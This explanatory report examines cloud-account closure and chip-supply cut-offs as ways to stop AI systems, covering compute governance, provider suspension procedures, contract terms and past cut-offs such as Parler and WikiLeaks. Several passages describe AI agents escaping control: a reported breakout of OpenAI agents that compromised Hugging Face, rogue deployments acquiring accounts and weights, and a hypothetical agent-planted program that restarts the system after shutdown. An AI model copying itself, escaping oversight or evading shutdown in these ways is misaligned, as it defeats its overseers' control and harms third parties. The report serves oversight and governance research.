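# Cutting off cloud accounts and chip supplies as ways to stop an AI system

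## What does an AI system run on, and who can take it away?

Some leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all the hardware their systems run on from cloud providers, companies that hire out computing power in their data centres. A small number of firms design and make the chips inside. A provider that closes an account, or a supplier that stops shipping chips, can therefore stop an AI system, weaken it or hold back its growth without changing its software. How well this would work depends on where the system runs, who owns the machines and whether anyone knows which machines it is using.

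### Weights, training and inference

In the AI field, "compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The most important chips are accelerators, also called AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

Developers train a model by feeding a neural network huge quantities of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the network's nodes whenever it makes a mistake. The final strengths, stored as numbers in a file, are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. In a remark reproduced by the programmer Simon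 Willison, Jason Clinton of Anthropic described the company's Claude 3 model as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load and never change.

Running a finished model is called inference, and a single copy needs far less hardware than training did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a few. It also estimates that the best openly released models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

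Serving the public takes much more, because millions of people want answers at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

### From the application to the chip

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant built on Claude to summarise a contract. The application sends the text over the internet to Anthropic's API, which lets outside programs use a model. Software there checks the account, may screen the text for prohibited uses, and passes the request to a pool of servers that hold the model's weights in memory. The accelerators in those servers compute the answer a fragment of a word at a time, and it returns by the same path. If the lawyer is using an agent, a model given tools and left to pursue a goal over many steps, the application repeats this process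 for every step. An agent that loses its servers can't compute its next step, but whatever it has already sent or set running elsewhere stays in place.

An AI system can run on servers with different kinds of chips. Anthropic told customers in a 2025 review of faults that it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). Two requests sent in the same minute can run on chips designed by different companies.

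| Layer | Who controls it | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company that built the product | One product's access to the model |
| Model and weights | The developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | The model, from one customer or from everyone |
| Cloud account | A provider such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave | The servers, storage and networking that the developer rents |
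| Data centre | The cloud provider, or a property developer and investors | The building, its power and its cooling |
| Chip design | Chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States | New accelerators |
| Chip manufacture | Chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, with its own suppliers | The making of new chips for any designer |

Several of these layers can belong to one firm. Amazon designs Trainium chips, owns data centres full of them, rents those to Anthropic and resells Claude to its own cloud customers. When Anthropic announced that it was expanding this arrangement, Amazon's chief executive spoke of a commitment to run Anthropic's models on Trainium for the next decade. A single layer can also have several owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that technology companies own some of their hardware jointly with outside investors or the firm that built the data centre.

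Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta have in-house AI laboratories, so the same board of directors oversees both the laboratory and the compute it uses. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, owns most of the compute it uses and has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

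The developer is usually best placed to stop its own model, and a 2026 case shows how quickly it can act. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored general access on July 1. No cloud provider closed an account and no chipmaker held back a shipment. Cloud providers and chipmakers become important when a developer refuses to act, or when the system no longer runs where the developer can reach it.

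### Why hardware is easier to withhold than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for controlling AI through its hardware. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and bases its argument on four properties of compute.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each server holds eight chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A load of that size needs an industrial building, a grid connection and permits.

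Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must have it or rent it from someone who does, and the holder can disconnect the network or the power. A chip also cannot do two jobs at once. Software has neither property. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a leaked weights file would spread in much the same way.

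Anyone can also count chips and compare their specifications, whereas skill and algorithms have no comparable measure. A common unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips comes to about 2.3. The unit ignores differences in how chips perform on real work, but it is good enough for adding up the computing power of a fleet.

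The last property is a concentrated supply chain, in which a few steps of design and manufacture have only one or two capable firms.

This argument was mostly about training new models. Sastry and colleagues were much less hopeful about models already in use, because a single copy runs on so little hardware that finding it would be extremely difficult. This is partly why they proposed regulating development. Restricting compute is therefore harder to use against a running system than against the training of a new one.

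Later work has mostly weakened the case for controlling training. Algorithms keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year, by a factor of between three and sixty in the estimates Barnett collects. A training run that fills 10,000 chips today would need about 120 of the same chips in four years at the slowest of those rates, or fewer than 200 in one year at the fastest. Training may also not need one large site. The simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggest that 101 groups of chips, each small enough to escape monitoring under a proposed international agreement, could together match the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Working over ordinary internet connections would roughly triple the cost, but a determined group could afford that.

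One reply is that experiments also need chips, so restricting compute may slow the improvement of algorithms, an effect that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) set out to measure. The other, from Sastry and colleagues, is that cheaper training helps everyone. Older capabilities spread to small operators, but whoever has the most chips still gets the most capable models. This second reply holds only if the danger comes from the most capable models, because a model that is already dangerous does not become safer when a better one exists.

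Developers now get much of the improvement in their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways around rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. But a running system that needs many chips to do its best work is a better target for a shutoff than one that needs few. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that heavy demand for compute at the time of use may also push users onto cloud infrastructure, where a provider can check who they are.

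*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a different objection, that control mechanisms belonging to one vendor or state could entrench its power. It cites earlier work on how governments might use such mechanisms to shut down ordinary computing they found inconvenient. Sastry and colleagues had raised the same worry and wanted controls limited to industrial-scale compute, with legal safeguards.

### Two levers

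Closing a cloud account takes away computing capacity that an AI system is already using. The provider can suspend the account, which blocks its services until the provider restores them, or terminate it, which ends the contract and leads to the deletion of the customer's stored data. Halting chip supplies cuts off future deliveries of new chips, as well as the spare parts and servicing that keep old ones working.

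Epoch AI's middle estimates are that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 a year later. If all chip deliveries worldwide had stopped at the end of 2024, OpenAI would have kept its 386,000 but missed most of the increase, except where its cloud providers reassigned chips from other customers. If all its cloud providers had closed its accounts at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have lost nearly all its computing power at once.

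The two methods also require different information. A cloud provider has to identify the right account, but can then act against that customer alone. Sastry and colleagues preferred cloud restrictions to withholding chips for this reason, since a provider can set conditions on use and tighten them when a customer breaks them. A chip supplier can cut off supply without knowing where a dangerous system runs, but this also deprives harmless customers of chips.

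### Three targets

If a developer's model misbehaves in its normal deployment, the developer knows where it runs and can usually stop it more precisely than a cloud provider could, by withdrawing the model or a single customer's access. Closing the developer's cloud account is a cruder fallback because it would take down every other service on the account. It also requires someone to have traced the problem to its source. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, and during that time no outsider could have told a cloud provider which account to close.

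A copy may instead run without authorisation on rented machines. The research organisation METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. Such a deployment might begin on the developer's own servers. To move elsewhere, a copy would need its weights, machines to run on, and money or credentials for a new account. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes separate tests for these steps, including signing up for an Amazon cloud account and passing a simple identity check. An agent without its own weights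 could also rent a commercial model through an API, but the model's developer could still cut it off.

Closing accounts works well against an unauthorised copy once somebody has found it, but finding it is difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down a system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but that tracking one down may be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Halting chip supplies would have little effect on a copy that needs only a few chips already in service.

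The last case is an AI system that controls its own hardware, whether through a company, a human partner or direct possession. It has no cloud account to close. Halting supplies would deny it new chips and parts, but it could keep running on what it had. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore extends his plan beyond the cloud to the networks, power, factories and robots that such a system would depend on. He reserves shutting down power and production for the gravest emergencies because of the harm to people. The plan has not been tested in a real emergency.

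An AI system could control hardware without owning it. It might direct servers that a company owns or leases from a cloud provider, and the owner would still have the right to take them back. But a cloud provider that does not know an AI system controls its servers may never use that right. A system could also move gradually from controlling hardware to owning it.

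## What does closing a cloud account remove from a running AI system?

When a provider closes a cloud account, it shuts off the servers within minutes or hours but usually keeps the stored data for weeks or months in case the customer returns. An AI system that runs only on those servers stops when they do. It can start again if someone or something outside the account has access to a copy of its weights and can load them onto other machines.

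### What stops, and when

The three largest cloud businesses are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AWS groups a customer's machines, storage, network settings and access keys into accounts, Azure groups them into subscriptions, and Google Cloud groups them into projects.

Google Cloud gives the fullest description of how a provider acts against a customer. When it suspends a project for breaking its terms, it shuts down the running workloads, locks the users out and emails the owner instructions for an appeal. Google usually gives the owner a chance to fix the problem first, but it may suspend the project without warning if the violation creates a security emergency. Staff answer appeals within two business days. After nine months of suspension, Google marks the project for deletion, which takes about another 30 days, although some stored files are deleted much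 sooner.

Google also has to suspend the right account. Disabling one person's login does not stop a project that has another active owner, but suspending a billing account stops every resource attached to it.

Azure leaves the customer slightly more access. When Microsoft disables a subscription, it "deallocates" the virtual machines (software-defined computers that each run on part of a physical server), which frees the hardware for other customers. Microsoft also takes back temporary network addresses and makes storage read-only. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, the customer can still retrieve or delete what is in the subscription but cannot create or change anything. Someone with valid credentials might therefore be able to copy out an AI system's weights after its machines have stopped. A provider trying to contain a dangerous system would also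 need to block that access.

AWS's published steps cover customers closing their own accounts. After closure, the customer loses access to all services and can sign in only to view old bills, reach the account settings or contact support. Other AWS accounts lose any access they had to the closed account's data. Closure can take several hours to reach every service and region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), so a system spread over several regions might keep running in one after stopping in another. Web addresses registered through the account last a little longer, because AWS sends daily warnings for up to five days before suspending them.

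| | AWS account | Azure subscription | Google Cloud project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops first | Access to services, within hours everywhere | Virtual machines and most other services | All running workloads |
| Customer's access to stored data | None unless the account reopens | Read and delete only | None unless the suspension ends |
| Time in which to reverse it | 90 days | Up to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription | About nine months |
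| What follows | Deletion of everything except audit trails | Deletion | Deletion over about 30 days |

Deletion takes time even after these periods end. Microsoft commits to removing customer data and backups from its main services within another 90 days. AWS keeps any audit trails a customer has set up, so investigators could still study what an AI system did in an account after its other contents are deleted.

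Customers can destroy their own data faster. Google normally allows 30 days to restore a project that its owner has shut down, but Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* warns that files in storage may disappear immediately if they lack "soft delete", a setting that retains deleted files for a time. An operator who wanted to hide what a system had been doing could shut down the project before the provider stepped in.

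Reversing a closure also takes longer than ordering one. A restored Google project can take up to 36 hours to work fully, and its owner may have to restart some services by hand. To reopen an AWS account, the customer must contact support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it.

Providers built these delays to protect ordinary customers from mistakes, and they are also useful when a shutoff might be a mistake. But advance notice, which gives an honest company time to fix a fault, also gives an AI system, or the people running it, time to copy the weights somewhere else.

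### What is lost and what survives

Working memory is the only thing that nobody can restore. A server's memory holds the weights and the intermediate results of every conversation in progress, and all of it is lost when the machine stops. The stored copy of the weights is unharmed, but unfinished work survives only where the software saved it. An agent forty steps into a task has to resume from its last saved step or start again.

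The system also loses its endpoints, the network addresses other programs use to reach it, so programs elsewhere that depend on it start to receive errors.

An agent may need credentials, such as keys for an email service, a payment company or a code repository. Closing the cloud account cuts the agent off from any copies stored there, but the keys remain valid at the companies that issued them, and anyone with another copy can still use them. To contain the agent fully, somebody would have to ask each company to cancel the keys it issued.

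Closing the account does not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and there may be thousands of these if the developer has published the weights. The same model on another company's servers keeps running, and so does any program the agent has installed on other people's machines.

A stored copy of the weights cannot rent a server or load itself into memory. A person, another agent or an automatic program outside the closed account has to do that. If none does, the system stays off, no matter how many copies exist.

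### Closing an account and blocking a user

When an AI developer blocks a user, the effect is different from closing a cloud account. Suppose a company runs a sales agent on AWS servers, and the agent sends its questions to Claude through Anthropic's API. If Anthropic blocks the company, the agent can no longer get answers from Claude, but its program, customer records and email keys remain on the servers. The company's programmers can connect the agent to another model, perhaps the same day.

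If AWS closes the company's account instead, Claude keeps working for everyone else and Anthropic still accepts the company's API key. The company loses access to the agent's program and records. But the agent needs very little hardware, since the heavy computing happens on Anthropic's side, so with a recent backup the company could run the agent from an office computer.

If an agent uses a model hosted elsewhere, having the model's developer block its access is often a stronger measure than closing the agent's cloud account, at least until the agent finds a substitute model. A block has no effect on a system that has its own copy of the weights, so the account to close in that case is the one that provides its accelerators. Even closing the developer's own cloud account may not take a model off the market, because several leading models are also sold through other clouds.

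### Three accidents

Accidents give some idea of how long recovery takes. The best-documented deletion happened to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members and over $135 billion invested. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, a block of machines reserved for one customer. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), they left one field blank, so the system gave the private cloud a fixed one-year term and deleted it automatically when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google's software warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

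UniSuper first told its members of a disruption on May 2, 2024. They could log in again from midday on May 9, and the fund restored the last of its online services on May 15 (UniSuper, 2024). Engineers from both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with their databases, applications and network settings.

The fund had duplicated its systems in two locations, but the deletion removed both because they belonged to the same private cloud. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper credited backups at another provider with limiting the loss of data. Google later added that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, had also survived and helped. The deletion did not affect the rest of UniSuper's Google account. According to UniSuper (2025), an independent audit described the backups across several clouds as crucial. The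 fund reported that it had lost no member data.

Two weeks is a poor forecast for an AI system, though. UniSuper had its provider's full help, which a customer cut off on purpose would not get. UniSuper also had to get hundreds of machines working together again, while a bare AI system needs only its weights, a program to run them and some accelerators. A commercial AI service with millions of users, billing records and safety filters would be closer to UniSuper's position.

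A mistaken suspension in 2026 is closer to a provider closing an account. Railway runs applications for other companies and developers and has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*. Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account at 22:20 UTC on May 19. InfoQ (2026) reported that the suspension was part of an automated action against many accounts, and that Google had not publicly explained it.

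Railway lost its dashboard, its databases and the machines it rented from Google. Its machines with other providers kept working for a while, but they relied on routing information from a control system in the Google account. Those machines became unreachable too as their saved copies of that information expired. An AI system spread over several clouds could have the same weakness if one account contains the software that directs the rest of the system.

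*Railway Hit by 8-Hour Outage After Google Cloud Wrongly Suspended Its Account*, published by Random Chaos, reports that Google restored access to the account within nine minutes. The outage still lasted about eight hours, because recovering the disks, machines and network connections took the rest of the night. Rather than wait, one of Railway's business customers made an emergency move to Azure. So a provider that suspends an account by mistake can't undo the harm just by restoring access, and a customer with its data in order can be running elsewhere in about a day.

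The AWS outage of October 2025 showed how much can depend on one region, although it didn't involve a closed account. It began in northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on October 19 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The fault was in the software that maintains domain name system (DNS) entries for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. DNS turns names into the numeric addresses that computers use.

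AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of an updating program that ran at the same time. One was running late and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the entry empty. The software could not fix this, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

AWS engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 am, but by then other systems had failed. The software that manages AWS's physical servers relied on the DynamoDB database to check each one regularly. When the database came back, the software tried to re-register so many servers at once that it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system selectively. Customers could not reliably start new machines until 1:50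 pm.

The Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) notes that Northern Virginia is AWS's oldest and busiest region and usually its cheapest, so a large share of customers put their systems there. During the outage, users reported problems at more than 2,500 companies, according to DownDetector figures in the Salina Post (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that users lost services including ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Amazon's Alexa+ assistant. Some effects reached beyond Virginia. For part of the night, certain customers could not sign in to manage their machines in other regions, and for almost three hours customers could not open a support case. Customers who kept copies of their database tables in another region could still use those copies.

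The virtual machines already running in Virginia kept working during the outage. Customers lost services because the databases, sign-in systems and connections around those machines failed. In the same way, cutting off an AI service's database or public address can make it disappear for its users while the model continues to run. A suspension has to stop the machines themselves, and the provider has to check that they have stopped.

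### An agent service before and after suspension

An imaginary company runs 400 agents on 64 accelerators, all in one account with provider A. Its model's weights take up one terabyte. The company keeps one copy of them in the same account and another in storage at provider B, where it has no accelerators. Every midnight it also copies the agents' task records and its software to B. At three in the afternoon, provider A suspends the account without warning and locks the company out.

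| Part of the service | Before | Just after suspension | If the suspension becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 accelerators at A | Running 400 agents | Stopped | Available to other customers |
| Weights at A | In use | Intact but locked | Deleted |
| Weights at B | Stored | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Task records | Up to date | Locked at A; the copy at B is 15 hours old | Only the old copy remains |
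| Email and payment keys at A | In use | Out of reach but still valid | Valid until the issuers cancel them |
| Emails and orders already sent | Out of the company's hands | Unchanged | Unchanged |

All 400 agents stop. The company's staff can still open an account for accelerators with provider B or another provider. If they can get one server with eight accelerators of the same kind, they can run about 50 agents at the old speed. The weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so a connection carrying ten billion bits a second transfers them in about 13 minutes, and one at a tenth of that speed takes a little over two hours. Finding 64 free accelerators and passing the new provider's checks could take much longer.

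Small changes to this arrangement would greatly alter the result. If the second copy of the weights had been in the same account, the company would have had nothing to restart from unless A restored access. If the company had wanted the agents stopped, nobody would have restarted them, and the copy at B would have stayed unused. If an agent had earlier set up a small program at a third company that watched for the shutdown, held payment details and could rent machines by itself, the system might have returned within hours without any person deciding to restart it. Provider A could not have seen this from inside its own account.

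A provider that suspects such an arrangement could suspend the account at once, or first watch its traffic to find out where the copies are. Watching might make the eventual shutdown more complete, but it leaves a possibly dangerous system running.

### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) run most of their AI in their own data centres. No other company hosts this part of their compute or has an account it could close to cut it off.

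This makes stopping a model easier in one way, because the company knows which machines it owns and can switch them off without checking a contract or giving notice. It may use the same tools it uses on customers. Google Cloud lists Google's internal projects among those that its customer support staff can't recover, which suggests that at least some of Google's own work runs in the same kind of project that it can suspend for customers.

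But all of this depends on the company wanting to stop. Amazon could stop Claude on its servers if Anthropic refused to act or failed to notice a problem, but when Google runs its own model in its own data centres, no outside cloud provider can step in. A government could order the company to act, and its electricity and network suppliers could in principle cut it off, but these measures are much less precise. Cutting the power to a building stops everything inside it, which at Google may include search, email and the systems of unrelated cloud customers.

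An unauthorised copy could also be harder for outsiders to notice on a developer's own machines, where only the developer is watching. On rented machines, the copy adds to a bill and may set off the provider's checks for abuse. If the developer uses AI agents to manage its data centres, those agents might have some control over the systems the company would use to shut them down. The company would then need a way to cut power or network access that the agents could not change.

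## When may a cloud provider cut off a customer, and when has one done so?

The standard contracts of the three largest cloud providers let them suspend a customer in an emergency without advance warning or a court order. In the best-known cases, a provider acted after pressure from politicians, journalists or sanctions. A large AI developer would be much harder to cut off than any of those customers, because a large share of the providers' expected future income comes from a few developers.

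### What the standard contracts allow

AWS claims the broadest powers. Its customer agreement, last updated on June 1 (AWS, 2026), lets it suspend any or all of its services as soon as it notifies the customer. AWS can do this if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or a third party to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. It does not have to show that any harm has happened yet. It can also suspend a customer that seriously breaches the contract, fails to pay or becomes insolvent.

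The security clause would probably cover most dangerous AI systems. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is a security risk to a third party. It would not help the operator to argue that nobody told the agent to do it, because the agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach of contract is to blame.

AWS can end a contract without giving a reason, normally with 30 days' notice. It can end one immediately if the problem that led to a suspension can't be fixed, or if the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days. It can also do so to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an official's request could be enough without a formal order.

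AWS gives a customer that has paid its bills 30 days to retrieve its data after an ordinary termination with notice. It doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause or at a government's request, so in those cases it could keep an AI system's operator from retrieving the system's weights.

Google gives customers more time to correct ordinary violations. In a 2025 version of its standard terms, Google Cloud promised to notify a customer that broke its acceptable use policy and give it 24 hours to correct the violation before suspending anything. It could skip the wait to protect its infrastructure or other customers, to comply with the law, or if it suspected that an outsider had got into the account. It could also suspend immediately for listed offences, such as mining cryptocurrency without permission. Google promised to lift a suspension once the cause was resolved and to explain its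 reasons on request where the law allowed.

Google has since made some of its terms stricter. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a September 2026 revision that lets Google terminate immediately if it decides a serious breach can't be cured. According to ConductAtlas, the version dated October 12 still included the 24-hour rule.

Microsoft accepts stricter limits than the other two. Its Online Subscription Agreement, which dates from 2019 and was still online in September 2026, requires it to limit a suspension to "the minimum necessary part" of its services and to lift the suspension once the reason for it ends. Microsoft gives notice first unless it reasonably believes it has to act immediately. If the customer has not dealt with the problem within 60 days, Microsoft can terminate the subscription and delete the data straight away. The agreement's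 section on termination gives Microsoft no general right to end a paid subscription without a reason.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension without advance warning | Security risk, possible liability, fraud or serious breach | Threat to Google's systems or customers, legal duty, suspected intrusion or a listed offence | Breach of the rules, if Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once |
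| Usual time to fix a policy violation | None required before suspension | 24 hours | "Reasonable notice" |
| Termination without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No general right for paid subscriptions |
| Limit on damages | Fees paid over 12 months | Fees paid over 12 months | Fees paid over 12 months |

All three companies also exclude claims for lost profits, except where the law forbids this. A start-up that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most about $12,000 for a wrongful suspension, even if the suspension ruined it, so a provider risks little by acting quickly against a small customer. For a developer that pays $10 billion a year, the same formula sets the limit at $10 billion, but the developer would still have to prove a kind of loss that the contract covers.

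A developer that spends billions on cloud services is unlikely to be on standard terms. Google's terms do not apply to customers that have signed a separate contract for the same services, and companies rarely publish such contracts in full. A large AI developer may have negotiated longer notice, narrower grounds for suspension or a requirement that the provider consult the developer's executives first. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a provider could cut off such a customer as quickly as it could a start-up.

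### Terms that mention AI

Cloud providers have begun to add terms about AI agents to their contracts, mainly to make customers responsible for the agents. Google Cloud added terms for agentic services in April 2025. By July 2026 its service terms defined AI agents as goal-oriented systems that act for a customer "in a supervised or autonomous manner". The terms make the customer solely responsible for what an agent does, for the systems it can reach and for supervising it where it could cause harm.

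The same terms let Google immediately suspend or terminate an AI service on suspicion of certain violations, including using the service to build a competing product, extracting parts of Google's models, and offering generative AI to people under 18. Most of these rules protect Google's business, and none deals with an agent that escapes its operator's control.

In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google extended its list of forbidden uses to cover AI agents as well as cloud services. Customers may not use agents for high-risk activities, to get around fees or usage limits, or to mine cryptocurrency without approval. In the 2025 version, breaking a rule on this list was grounds for immediate suspension. If Google has kept that provision, an agent that created extra accounts to get around a limit on its computing power could lose its servers without the 24-hour wait.

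Microsoft's rules come closer to addressing the fear that an AI system might copy itself. Its August 2026 acceptable use policy forbids customers to "exfiltrate the weights of any AI models" included in its online services. In February 2025, Microsoft had a similar rule for its generative AI services, but its general policy did not mention weights. The newer rule would cover an agent that stole a model Microsoft was hosting. It would probably not cover a customer's own model copying its weights to another provider, since customers are normally free to move their property.

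Microsoft also forbids attempts to access any service, device or network without authorisation, which would apply to an agent that hacked into new machines. It can look for violations in its AI services by running automated classifiers, programs that sort activity into permitted and suspicious. The clause allowing this dates from May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*. A 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services applied its restrictions to applications that act autonomously as well as to those that people direct.

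AWS's main grounds for suspension do not mention AI, but they are broad enough to cover it. A separate policy from AWS (2025) prohibits using its AI services for purposes such as deliberate disinformation and impersonation without consent. That policy may not cover a customer that rents plain servers and loads its own model onto them, but the general security clause would still apply.

Google's definition of an agent has a similar gap, because it covers only agents that customers create or start within Google's own agent services. An unauthorised copy of a model on rented accelerators would look to the provider like any other program. The provider would have to rely on its ordinary rules against hacking, fraud and non-payment, which a copy that paid its bills and attacked nobody might not break. AWS could still end the contract with 30 days' notice, but that would give the copy ample time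 to move.

### Four deliberate cut-offs

WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, moved its website to Amazon's servers in late November 2010. It was beginning to release about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, and attackers were flooding its previous host with traffic. On November 30, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about the site. Amazon removed it the next day.

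Amazon denied that it had cut off WikiLeaks because of the government's inquiry. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing documents that it did not own the rights to and that could put people in danger. The site was back within hours on servers in Sweden. When the company that handled its web address also dropped it, supporters set up hundreds of copies within days. Amazon had enforced its contract, but this had almost no effect on whether people could read the cables.

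Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler to say it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that it did not believe Parler could moderate its users effectively. It offered to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it elsewhere, and suspended the account on schedule.

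Parler sued on January 11, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach and had conspired with Twitter, a competitor. Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal court in Seattle, refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed immediate suspension and that Parler had offered only weak evidence of a conspiracy. She also rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host violent posts.

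Parler's chief executive had said the company avoided Amazon's proprietary software in case something like this happened, and that rebuilding might take up to a week. It took five weeks, until February 15, partly because other suppliers did not want Parler as a customer. An AI system might find a new host more easily, since Parler could not hide who it was but somebody could rent servers for an AI system under an unfamiliar company's name.

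On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. Within days Microsoft blocked the company's Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara said that Microsoft had given no warning and that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff. It arranged email with an Indian provider and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, about eight days after cutting them off.

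Nayara lost office software rather than the machines that run its refinery, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if Microsoft shut down servers. But it is good evidence that a provider may cut off a large company because of legal risk alone, even when the company disputes that any law applies. Microsoft was already in a dispute over the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, whom the United States had sanctioned.

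Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review and hired outside lawyers. On September 25, 50 days after the reports, it announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

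Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records, such as data on storage use in the Netherlands, and had not read the customer's content. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes. An AI model's weights are thousands of times smaller, so an operator with the same warning could move them much more easily.

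### Speed, warning and outside pressure

The decision to act usually takes longer than the shutdown. Amazon removed WikiLeaks within about a day of the call from Lieberman's staff, and it gave Parler a little over a day's notice. Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200 because it had to find out what the customer was doing, and its promise not to look at customers' content made that harder. A provider would face the same difficulty with an AI system, because the system's accelerators do similar arithmetic whether it is answering customers' questions or planning an attack.

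If journalists or officials announce that they suspect an AI system on a particular cloud, whoever runs it can copy the weights before the provider finishes its review. Suspending the account during the review would prevent this, but some innocent customers would lose their service. AWS's contract allows it to suspend an account over a reasonably suspected risk.

A customer's recovery also depends on whether another company will host it. WikiLeaks had a willing host in Sweden and was back within hours. Parler had its data and portable software but needed five weeks to find a host and rebuild.

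None of the four providers acted on its own monitoring alone. AWS had been reporting violent posts to Parler for weeks, but it suspended Parler's account only after the attack on the Capitol. A warning about a dangerous AI system might have to come from a victim, a government or the system's developer, and even they may need days to trace the source, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Providers can also suspend customers without outside pressure, as Google did when its automated system mistakenly suspended Railway. Automation removes the delay of a human decision, but the Railway case gives providers a reason to exempt their largest customers from automatic suspension. Mistakenly suspending OpenAI or Anthropic would interrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use.

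### Would a provider cut off its largest AI customers?

None of the four customers was vital to its provider's finances, but a few AI developers are vital to theirs. The table below draws on company results for late 2025, along with announcements and press reports of individual contracts. Contracted revenue is money that customers have committed to pay for services the provider has not yet delivered.

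| Provider | Contracted revenue | Share from AI developers | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | About 45% from OpenAI | About 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025 |
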